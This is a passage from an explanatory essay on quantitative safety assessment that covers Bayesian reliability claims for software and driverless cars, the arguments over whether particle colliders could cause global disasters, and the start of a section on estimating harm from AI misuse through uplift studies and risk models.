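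In this example, a single failure would reduce the worst-case chance to zero and keep it there, however many demands the software had handled. The 90% belief allows the software to be perfect, so the worst prior places all of that 90% on perfection, which a failure rules out. The remaining 10% may then lie arbitrarily close to a pfd of 1. Salako and Muhammad defend this result as an accurate account of how little the assessor has claimed. To avoid it, the assessor also needs evidence that the software is not quite perfect and that it is very unlikely to be much worse than the target.

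A prior that is cautious for one question can also be optimistic for another. Suppose the assessor in the first example instead wants to know how confident to be that the pfd is below one in 10,000. The worst prior for this question puts the remaining 10% just above one in 10,000, and the confidence after the test is 96%. Reusing the earlier prior would give 100%, because it put the remaining 10% at one in 12,000, which meets the target. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that assessors who reuse a "worst-case" prior this way can be too optimistic without noticing.

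### Driverless cars with and without a death

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to RAND's question. They imagined a company that aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers and has some confidence, *θ*, of having succeeded before it tests them on public roads. The claim to prove is more modest, that the cars are at least as safe as people. In the worst case, cars that meet the goal only just meet it, and cars that miss it are just slightly worse than people. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the claim is true are then approximately

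*θ*/(1 − *θ*) × e^(*n*(*p* − *ε*))

where *p* is the human death rate per mile and *ε* is the goal, a hundredth of *p*. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The table gives the mileage that reaches those odds, and the confidence that Waymo's 271.3 million miles would support if they had involved no deaths.

| Belief before road tests that the cars meet the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence | Confidence after 271.3 million such miles |
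|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 67% |
| 49% | 275 million | 95% |
| 90% | 69 million | 99.4% |

The method can require more or less mileage than RAND's, depending on the assessor's prior belief. An assessor with a strong belief needs a quarter of RAND's mileage, and one with a weak belief needs nearly twice RAND's mileage. RAND's figure matches a belief of about 49%, although classical statistics does not use prior beliefs.

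One death during testing makes the method much stricter. By the classical calculation, it raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. With a 90% prior belief that the cars meet the goal, the formula that Zhao and colleagues derive for tests with failures raises the distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is so large because the belief allows the cars to be far better than the goal. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. In the worst case, any cars that meet the goal have this minimum rate. A death would then be extremely unlikely if the cars met the goal, so it is strong evidence that they do not.

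The assessor also needs evidence for the lower limit of 10⁻¹⁵, because it strongly affects the required distance. If the best possible car had a rate of 10⁻¹² instead, the required distance after one death would drop to about 920 million miles.

### Three ways to use earlier products

If a manufacturer has a good record with the same development process, statisticians can turn that record into a prior with the kind of hierarchical model used in drug trials. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes two drawbacks. The assessor has to describe how reliability varies between products, which is even harder than describing the reliability of one. The old products must also closely resemble the new one, but manufacturers often cite experience from other industries.

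The record also has to be long enough. Under the formula for successful projects given earlier, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), eight successes in eight projects would support the 90% belief in the software example. But a product counts as a success only if its pfd is at most one in 100,000, and confirming that for one product at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 demands without a failure. A company cannot count eight products as confirmed successes just because it has heard of no failures.

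A closer comparison is possible when a new system replaces an old one and does the same job in the same place, as often happens with a nuclear plant's protection system. Regulators in other industries already reason this way. The FDA clears some medical devices as "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, and French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to its predecessor. Littlewood and colleagues express such a claim as a probability, *c*, that the new system's pfd is no higher than the old one's.

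If the old system's pfd is known to be *q* and the assessor has confidence *c* that the new system is an improvement, the worst-case chance that the new system fails on its next demand is 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). With *q* at one in 1,000 and *c* at 90%, this is about 10%, because the new system might fail on every demand if it is not an improvement. If the assessor is instead 99% sure that the old pfd is at most one in 1,000 and 90% sure of the improvement, a modest test of 1,000 failure-free demands lowers the worst case from 11% to 0.104%. With these beliefs alone, further tests can never lower it below 0.1%, the limit the assessor set for the old system. If the assessor can also justify a 50% belief that the old system has no faults, 10,000 failure-free demands lower the worst case to 0.004%.

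Some assessors might take a shortcut and use the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one. This can be optimistic even if the new system is certainly no worse. Suppose the old system was equally likely to have a pfd of one in 100 or one in 10,000. The new system has the same pfd in the good case, but in the bad case engineers have improved it to one in 1,000. Each row of the table starts with equal probabilities for the two cases and then adds 1,000 demands without a failure.

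| Prior for the new system | Chance that the bad version passes | Probability of the bad version afterwards | Chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system's distribution (1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000) | 0.004% | 0.005% | 1.0 in 10,000 |
| Improved system (1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000) | 37% | 29% | 3.6 in 10,000 |

After passing the test, the improved system deserves less confidence than the old one would, even though it is at least as good in every case. The test would have exposed the old system's bad version almost at once, so passing would have been strong evidence against that version. The improved system's bad version passes more than a third of the time, so passing is much weaker evidence. An assessor who used the old distribution would underestimate the chance of failure by a factor of 3.6.

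Littlewood and colleagues prove that this can happen with any continuous distribution for the old system. In one of their examples, the old system's pfd has a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution, with a mean of about one in 1,000, and the new system is certain to be no worse. After 10,000 failure-free demands, using the old distribution as the prior gives an expected pfd of 0.8 in 10,000, but the worst case is 1.4 in 10,000.

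The third way to use earlier products is to move a system that has worked well to an easier environment. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, discuss such "proven in use" arguments. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako and colleagues consider this too strict, because a small change makes old evidence less relevant but not worthless.

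They explain what makes an environment easier by dividing demands into types. If type *i* makes up a share *tᵢ* of all demands and the system fails on it with probability *qᵢ*, the overall pfd is the sum of the products *tᵢqᵢ*. For example, a controller might fail on one hard demand in 1,000 and one easy demand in 100,000. If half of its demands are hard, its pfd is about five in 10,000. In a factory where only a tenth are hard, its pfd is about one in 10,000. The same reasoning supports stress testing, in which engineers include more hard demands than the system will meet in use. The reasoning fails if the engineers misjudge which demands are hard, or if the new environment changes how often the system fails on demands of the same type.

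### Moving a car to another city

Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles such doubts would require if a company's car had already driven 69 million miles without a death in one city. They kept the 90% belief that the car meets its goal in that city, and wanted 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers in a second city. If the company is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no more miles. If it is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more without a death, and if it is 80% sure, about 170 million.

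The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles needed when starting from nothing with a 90% belief, because that calculation assumes a strong belief about the car's safety in the second city. In the calculation for a move, the company has that belief only about the first city and is just 80% sure that the second is no worse.

Driving more in the first city reduces the distance needed in the second, but only up to a point. If the record in the first city becomes extremely good, the worst case is that the car is almost perfect there and slightly worse than people in the second city, and more success in the first makes that combination more probable. In later examples by Salako and colleagues, with 95% confidence in the improvement, the benefit peaks between 460 and 530 million miles and then declines.

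In practice, few engineers would trust a car less because it had driven more miles safely. The decline in confidence occurs because the stated beliefs do not rule out excellent performance in one city going with poor performance in another. An assessor with evidence against that possibility can add a belief, for example that the chance of an improvement does not depend on how good the car was in the first city. Salako and colleagues caution that assessors must base such beliefs on evidence, and that choosing them to get a more favourable answer would be unethical and dangerous.

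### Failures that come in bursts

All of these calculations assume that failures are independent, meaning that a failure on one demand or mile does not change the chance of failure on the next. Software failures are often not independent. The temperature and pressure readings in a reactor change gradually, so a program that mishandles one set of readings may well mishandle the next few. According to Salako and Muhammad, earlier studies that allowed for correlated failures found that small departures from independence can change the results significantly.

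Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program's probability of failure on demand is one in 100,000, and thinks that otherwise it is one in 10,000. If failures are independent, about 8,300 demands without a failure raise the 90% to 95%. But suppose the worse program fails in bursts of ten on average, while the better one has only single failures. The worse program then starts a burst about once in 100,000 demands, as often as the better one fails. A record without failures is equally probable for both, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the assessor's confidence stays at 90%, however long the test.

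Bursts of failures can be easy to spot once a failure has occurred, but a test without failures gives no sign of them. An assessor can reduce the problem by drawing test demands at random from separate scenarios instead of running them in sequence. That would show how often the program fails on a typical demand but might miss faults that appear only after long operation. The assumption that failures are independent is also doubtful for driverless cars, since snow or an unfamiliar road layout could make many cars with the same software fail on the same day.

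### Where the first belief comes from

Critics can fairly object that the assessor starts very close to the conclusion. In the driverless car example, a 90% belief that the cars are 100 times safer than people implies at least 90% confidence that they are as safe as people. The 69 million miles raise this confidence from 90% to 95%. Testing by driving whether the cars are 100 times safer would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death, 100 times RAND's figure.

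Zhao and colleagues suggest looking for evidence in the car's design. A car might have a simple backup system that only detects danger and brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers could build the backup without machine learning and check it with established methods, which do not work well for the main driving software. The assessor would then ask what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of dangerous faults. Simulations could provide further evidence if the assessor has reason to trust them.

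Waymo offers some evidence of this kind. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated how its software would have driven. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This supports the belief that the cars would avoid many deaths that people cause. But the simulations began with human crashes, so they provide little evidence about deaths that only driverless cars might cause. Kalra and Paddock mention crashes caused by cyberattacks as one such risk.

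Evidence for a 90% belief is easier to find when the target is less extreme. Suppose a farm vehicle must fail less than once in 1,000 miles and is designed to fail less than once in 10,000. If the company has a 90% belief that the vehicle meets the design goal, about 830 miles without a failure give 95% confidence that it meets the requirement, compared with 3,000 by the classical method. The company could also check the belief in about 30,000 miles. When the target is the death rate of human drivers, no comparable check is possible before millions of people have used driverless cars.

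The method's defenders accept this limit. Salako and Muhammad write that for extremely reliable systems, the stated beliefs will strongly influence the result, and that researchers still need to find out when those beliefs are justified. The method does remove the extra optimism that comes from choosing a distribution arbitrarily. It also narrows the dispute to one or two statements that a regulator can question, such as the 90% and the goal it refers to.

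### Software that changes with every update

Lorenzo Strigini, one of the researchers behind conservative Bayesian inference, says that RAND's argument assumes no change in the vehicle or in how people use it (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). But companies regularly change the car's software. Strigini still considers RAND's conclusion right, because a company that relies only on accident-free miles has to wait a very long time.

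Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven with many software releases, so for the newest release most of the mileage is prior evidence from its predecessors. The company says that dividing the miles by release would leave too little data for each, and that recent releases account for a growing share. It checks every new release against set criteria before deployment, and afterwards uses the road record to test whether this approval process works.

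The calculation for a second city also applies to a new version of the software. Suppose one version had driven all 271.3 million miles without a death, and the assessor had begun with the 90% belief. If the assessor is 99% sure that an update is no worse, the worst-case confidence that the new version is at least as safe as human drivers is 98% before it has driven a mile. If the assessor is only 95% sure, this drops to 94%. If each of 20 successive updates independently has a 99% chance of being no worse than the version before it, the chance that none of them made the car worse is only 82%.

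When software fails during a test, engineers could fix the fault, discard the earlier results and start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad describe a stricter rule by Littlewood and Wright (1997), which keeps the failure in the record and assumes that the fix made no difference. With a uniform prior, it takes 4,602 demands without a failure to reach 99% confidence that the software will handle the next 46. If the software fails on demand 1,000, starting again would allow it to pass after 5,602 demands in total, while the stricter rule requires 9,229. The stricter rule ignores a real repair, but it prevents a team from repeating the test until the software passes by luck.

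When companies test cars with a human supervisor, they record how often the supervisor or the car ends automatic driving. These disengagements have become less frequent over the years, and some analysts have tried to use the trend as evidence of safety. Zhao and colleagues consider it useful for planning but unsafe as evidence that a car is ready. One update can make the car much more dangerous even if most updates improve it, and this will not show in the trend until the failures begin. Supervisors may also intervene less as they come to trust the car, even when intervention is needed.

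A separate backup system could reduce the effect of software updates on safety. If the backup prevents most accidents and engineers don't change it, the car's overall safety may stay roughly constant while the main software changes. Zhao and colleagues offer this only as a first approximation, because each update also changes the mistakes that the backup has to catch. An unchanged backup may handle the new software's mistakes less well than it handled the old software's.

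## Particle colliders, where the test is itself the hazard

A crash in a driverless car test harms a few people, and engineers can learn from it. In 1999 some people feared that a new particle collider could destroy the Earth. If they were right, switching it on to check could have left no one to use the result. A first week without incident would not have proved them wrong either, because the danger might come from one collision among billions, or from an object that took years to grow.

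A collider accelerates two beams of particles to almost the speed of light and collides them. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, started up in 2008 and mostly collides protons, at much higher energies. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how alarm over RHIC spread after the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that it might produce strangelets. He considered a disaster "not plausible", but newspapers and magazines covered the story.

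Physicists examined three possible disasters:

- A microscopic black hole might settle inside the Earth and swallow it.
- A strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter rich in particles called strange quarks, might turn every atomic nucleus it touched into more strange matter.
- In vacuum decay, a violent collision might tip empty space into a state of lower energy, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

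The theoretical case against all three was strong. Brookhaven commissioned a review from four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be too weak to form a black hole by a factor of at least 10²². A strangelet would be dangerous only if four conditions held: strange matter was stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to do damage, a collision could make one, and it had a negative charge, because a positive one would repel other nuclei. Experts thought each condition unlikely, and compared making a cold strangelet in such a hot collision to making an ice cube in a furnace. But they could not calculate the properties of strange matter reliably, and theory alone gave no firm bound on vacuum decay. The reviewers therefore looked for an analogue in nature.

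### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space that constantly strike the Earth and other bodies. The argument from them has four premises:

1. Cosmic rays cause collisions at energies as high as the collider's, or higher.
2. They have done so far more often than the collider ever will.
3. If such collisions could cause a disaster, some already would have, and we would see the damage.
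4. The natural collisions match the collider's in every way that affects the danger.

CERN's first safety group used this argument in 2003 and found no basis for any conceivable threat from the LHC. A second group updated the figures in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). A cosmic-ray proton hitting a stationary target needs an energy of 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match an LHC collision, and astronomers have observed cosmic rays of about 10²⁰ electronvolts. Around 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays above the required energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Multiplying by the Earth's area and its age of 4.5 billion years gives more than 3 × 10²² collisions. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors, so cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of roughly 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth.

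The table gives similar counts from the two reviews. RHIC expected to make 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

| Where the natural collisions happened | Collider | Collider lifetimes already completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth | LHC | 10⁵ |
| The Sun | LHC | 10⁹ |
| All stars in the visible universe | LHC | 10³¹ |
| The Moon (iron hitting iron, at lower energies than RHIC's) | RHIC | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Anywhere close enough for the effects to have reached us (iron hitting iron) | RHIC | 5 × 10³⁵ |

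If natural collisions have amounted to *N* collider lifetimes without a disaster, Jaffe and colleagues take 1/*N* as the upper bound on the chance of disaster in one lifetime. For vacuum decay at RHIC, this gives 2 × 10⁻³⁶. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out a weakness in such bounds in a 2015 note to his paper *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). If the true chance were 1/*N*, there would still be a 37% chance of no disaster in *N* lifetimes. The rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of 3/*N*. Tripling the bound hardly matters for vacuum decay, but it matters more for strangelets, where some of the bounds were much higher.

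### Fast and slow collision products

The fourth premise is the weakest. A cosmic ray usually hits something at rest, so whatever the collision creates flies onward at high speed. In a collider, the beams meet head-on with equal momentum, so the products may be almost stationary. A fast strangelet would probably break up against other nuclei, but a slow one could survive and start to grow. A fast, uncharged black hole could pass through the Earth, but a slow one could stay inside it. The Earth and the Moon could therefore have survived billions of years of cosmic rays even if a collider were dangerous.

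Jaffe and colleagues allowed for the possibility that strangelets would break up on the Moon. Their bound depends on which lunar collisions are similar enough to RHIC's to count.

| Lunar collisions that count | Upper bound on the chance of disaster over RHIC's ten years |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at lower energies | 2 in 100 billion |
| Heavy nuclei such as gold on iron, at lower energies | 2 in a million |
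| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energies | 1 in 100,000 |
| Heavy nuclei such as gold on iron, at RHIC's energies | No useful bound |

The closest analogue gives the weakest bound, because very heavy nuclei are rare in cosmic rays. The reviewers trusted the first row most, since theory suggested that strangelets form more easily at lower energies and that iron nuclei produce them nearly as well as gold nuclei. If strangelets emerged only at rest relative to the centre of the collision, the Moon would give no bound.

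Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for natural collisions that would produce slow strangelets. Two cosmic rays sometimes meet almost head-on in space with nearly equal energy. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift in the surrounding gas, end up in a newly forming star and eventually make it explode like a supernova. A typical galaxy has no more than about five supernovae in a thousand years, so strangelets cannot be destroying many stars. From this, they derived an upper bound of 2 in 100 million on the risk from ten years of running RHIC.

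Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged a loophole in this argument too. A strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second, but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form, would decay harmlessly in space but have time to stop and begin growing on Earth. They considered this scenario contrived, but conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger.

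By 2008, data from RHIC showed that its collisions produced particles in the proportions expected from matter at about 1.6 trillion degrees. Copper nuclei, which are similar in size to iron, followed the same pattern as gold, which supported using iron as a substitute for gold. Ellis and colleagues concluded that the LHC was even less likely than RHIC to make strangelets. They needed this evidence because Dar and colleagues had calculated that their own supernova argument would be about 50,000 times weaker for the LHC's heavy-nucleus collisions. That would have raised the ten-year bound to around one in 1,000.

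Ellis and colleagues also noted that the first thousand heavy-ion collisions at the LHC would be enough for an initial check of the furnace model. Operators who start cautiously can therefore test a premise of the safety argument, even if they cannot safely test its conclusion.

### White dwarfs and neutron stars

The LHC could not make black holes under Einstein's theory of gravity alone, but it might if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at very short distances. Physicists expect any such black holes to vanish within about 10⁻²⁷ seconds by emitting Hawking radiation, which nobody has yet observed directly. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) examines what would happen if this expectation were wrong.

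If cosmic rays had made charged black holes, electric forces would have slowed them, and the Earth or the Sun would have captured many of them. Both have survived, which rules out danger from charged black holes. A neutral black hole could pass through both, so Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs, the burnt-out remains of stars, which pack about the mass of the Sun into a body the size of the Earth. A heavy enough white dwarf could stop even neutral black holes in the theories that allow black holes to grow quickly.

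The argument depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its familiar form to a stronger one. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars long before they reached the ages astronomers observe. The two ranges overlap, so every possible distance falls within at least one of them.

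Giddings and Mangano assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars. They also allowed for cosmic rays consisting entirely of iron nuclei, which would make far fewer black holes than protons would. Even then, a white dwarf would trap more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years, and the slowest stage of its destruction would take at most about 80 million years. The paper lists eight suitable white dwarfs, with ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. All have weak magnetic fields, which matters because a strong field would drain energy from incoming cosmic rays.

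Neutron stars are even denser and can stop black holes that would escape a white dwarf, but their magnetic fields are much stronger. Giddings and Mangano also considered cosmic rays that strike a neutron star's companion star and make black holes there, some of which then fall into the neutron star.

### Why survival proves less than it seems

The third premise is also flawed, as Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, when RHIC had been running for five years. Observers can exist only where no disaster has yet killed them. Even if vacuum decay typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would be in a region that had escaped, and they would see the same long, peaceful history that we do.

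*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a simple model. A catastrophe has probability *P*, and humanity survives it with probability *Q*. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that people alive afterwards find a catastrophe in their past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, this is only 9%. If nobody can survive, it is zero, whatever the value of *P*.

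This problem affects the bound on vacuum decay most, because nobody could survive a decay that reached them. The Moon's survival is not much better evidence, since its rapid conversion to strange matter would release enough energy to threaten life on Earth. Distant white dwarfs largely avoid the problem because people here could survive their destruction and notice it. RHIC's measurements also largely avoid it, because physicists could have survived to see a result that contradicted the furnace model.

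Tegmark and Bostrom likewise used objects whose loss we would probably have survived, such as the other planets and stars more than ten billion years old. For vacuum decay, they used the Earth's formation date. If disasters strike at a constant rate, with an average wait of *τ*, the share of regions that last a time *t* is e^(−*t*/*τ*). The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If *τ* were one billion years, a region would be about 60 times as likely to last five billion years as 9.1 billion, so most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. Using estimates of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such disasters happen less than about once in a billion years. They assumed natural triggers were at least 1,000 times as frequent as those in colliders, which gave an upper bound of one in a trillion per year on the risk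 from colliders.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent objected that the Earth's age is no evidence about disasters that can strike a planet only once it exists. A strangelet passing through before the solar system formed would not have stopped the Earth from forming later. This objection to a general bound is sound, but it does not apply to vacuum decay, which would ruin a region whether or not planets had formed there. Kent also argued that the factor of 1,000 might be only ten under Jaffe and colleagues' most cautious assumptions, which would raise the bound to one in ten billion.

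### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these bounds assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a very small calculated risk can therefore be misleading. The full probability of disaster is

*P*(disaster) = *P*(disaster | sound) × *P*(sound) + *P*(disaster | flawed) × *P*(flawed)

where "sound" and "flawed" refer to the argument. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of disaster:

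0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Reducing the calculated risk further would barely change the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black hole disaster at the LHC. With that figure in the formula, the total would still be one in a million. The same limit applies to numerical confidence in a safety case.

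An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations, and Ord and colleagues give examples of each. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin greatly underestimated the Earth's age because nobody knew about radioactive heating. In 1954 the designers of the US nuclear test Castle Bravo expected four to eight megatons but got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one program used imperial units where another expected metric.

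To estimate how often such errors happen, they cite a statistical model of retractions in biomedical journals, which suggests that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. The supernova argument for RHIC has around 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere.

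These figures show that a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is plausible, but they do not show how often a flaw reverses the conclusion. Most of the statistical errors came from rounding or copying. Tegmark and Bostrom found a real mistake in the safety case for RHIC, but their corrected bound on the risk was still very small. Ord and colleagues also acknowledge that physics may have a lower error rate than medicine.

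The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate, and it matters just as much. Ord and colleagues consider a case where society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a flaw were one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume so low a figure without a substantial argument, and concluded that the 2008 safety report should not be the final word.

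### Kent's criticism of the RHIC bounds

Kent accepted the RHIC bounds for the sake of argument and asked whether they were small enough. A 2 in 100 million chance of killing six billion people corresponds to 120 expected deaths, and Jaffe and colleagues' bound of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to 60,000. He doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people.

In the first version of their review, the Brookhaven reviewers wrote that bounds as high as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed the phrase, tightened their calculations and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new approval based on the revised review. He also corrected Dar and colleagues' claim that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. Their bound would allow a high probability of destroying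 the Earth over that period.

For comparison, Kent cited British rules on nuclear waste, under which risks to a small group of people should be below about one in a million per year. Scaling this to the whole population gives a limit of around 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and counting future generations would make the limit far stricter.

Kent stressed that a bound is not an estimate, and that both studies were consistent with no risk at all. His figure of 120 deaths is therefore the most that the supernova argument allows. Alvaro De Rújula, who helped develop that argument, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But people who must decide using the bound alone need to know whether a risk that high would be acceptable, and the multiplication helps them judge that.

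Other critics replied that the calculation ignored the benefits of research. Kent agreed that benefits could justify taking a risk, but said they could not justify calling it negligible. Some physicists suggested accepting any risk smaller than the risk of extinction by an asteroid, which Kent put at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ per year. He answered that an industry could not excuse killing 10,000 bystanders a year by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

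### Whether several arguments are safer than one

Jaffe and colleagues mainly reply that they never needed the cosmic-ray bounds. A loophole in a bound does not make dangerous strangelets more likely, and the theoretical reasons against them remain. In terms of Ord and colleagues' formula, they are claiming that the chance of disaster is very low even if the cosmic-ray argument is flawed.

Independent arguments reduce the problem considerably. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of disaster is one in 1,000 when every argument is flawed, the second term drops from one in a million with one argument to one in a billion with two. But if there is also a one in 10,000 chance that a shared assumption is wrong and ruins both arguments, the term rises to about one in ten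 million.

Kent doubted that the theory and the bounds were independent, because the bounds rely on theoretical assumptions about how strangelets form, move and decay. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), he argued that a bound deserves no more confidence than the assumptions behind it. To trust a bound of 2 in a million, for example, one must be almost certain of every assumption used to derive it.

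The safety case for black holes at the LHC is better protected against error. Giddings and Mangano argue that black holes should decay, that stable ones should not be able to lose their charge, and that observations of dense stars rule out dangerous neutral ones. The first two arguments rest on similar quantum principles and could fail together. In the third, they assume that both have failed and rely on astronomical observations and well-tested physics. Ord and colleagues praised this structure but wanted further work before the LHC went ahead.

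The arguments still shared some authors. Mangano worked at CERN and co-wrote the 2008 safety review, which relied on his paper with Giddings to address stable black holes. Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to join the debate, and wanted society to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone calculated the actual risk. Like Ord and colleagues, he also recommended appointing one team to make the case for safety and another to attack it.

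Ord and colleagues considered whether their reasoning would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is harmless. They replied that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also applied the formula to their own paper. Even with a 90% chance that they were wrong and the reported risk of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% chance that they were right would raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

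## Harm from AI misuse, estimated from benchmarks and expert judgement

Cosmic rays provide evidence about the safety of particle colliders because they cause more violent collisions than any collider, but nothing in nature shows how much an AI model would help a criminal. Nobody can test this directly, least of all for biological weapons or attacks on a power grid, because the test would involve letting some attackers use the model in real attacks, denying it to others and comparing the damage. Assessors therefore rely on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for scoring AI models), experiments in which people attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, and records of past attacks. In December 2025 the research group SaferAI published a method for turning such evidence into an estimate of yearly damage and applied it to cybercrime.

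### What human studies measure

The closest substitute for a direct test is an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with an AI model and others attempt it without. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define uplift as a ratio:

*U* = average score with AI / average score without AI

People in the group without AI may still use search engines and other ordinary tools, as a real attacker could. Vaccaro and colleagues also want the AI to attempt the task alone, to show whether the people add anything. If people score zero without AI and succeed with it, the ratio of the two scores is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the AI has made a new kind of attacker possible.

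Their review of public evaluations lists nine, five of which reported a ratio.

| Task | Participants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Plan how to acquire a biological weapon | Not published | 2.1 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| The same kind of task, in another trial | Not published | 2.5 (Claude Opus 4), 1.7 (Claude Sonnet 4), 1.5 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Reconstruct a virus | Not published | 1.97 (Claude Opus 4.5), 1.82 (Claude Opus 4), 1.32 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
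| Research tasks for creating a biological threat | 100 people | 1.15 |
| Plan a biological attack | 15 teams | 0.94 |

Only one of the nine studies concerned hacking. Meta gave 62 of its staff a cybersecurity challenge and found no significant benefit from AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because a real benefit could easily go undetected in a study this small. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to decide in advance how large an effect would worry them, and then recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

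A fivefold uplift is one suggested example of a worrying effect, but that threshold does not suit every task. If people score 40% without AI, a perfect score with AI is only a 2.5-fold uplift.

The tasks are also stand-ins for dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking how well performance on one harmless task predicts performance on a similar one, and using the degree of similarity to judge whether the result carries over to the dangerous task. The standard they suggest is lax. In one place they require performance on the stand-in to explain at least 25% of the variation in performance on the other task, but in another they accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%. In their worked example, a stand-in with a similarity of 0.78 has an 88% chance of being valid, but the same formula gives a 68% chance to a stand-in with no similarity. They chose the formula's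 parameters for illustration, and nobody has yet estimated them from data.

### From scenarios to a formula

Uplift studies give a score on a task, but governments and AI companies want to know how much harm to expect. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes six steps for estimating that harm from such scores.

The first step is to choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gives 560 possibilities for cybercrime alone. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) narrows these to nine by favouring attacks that have been common in the past, dropping unrealistic combinations such as hobbyists attacking defence sites, and keeping those where the modellers expect AI to matter. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues,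 2026) finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI.

The second step splits each scenario into four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

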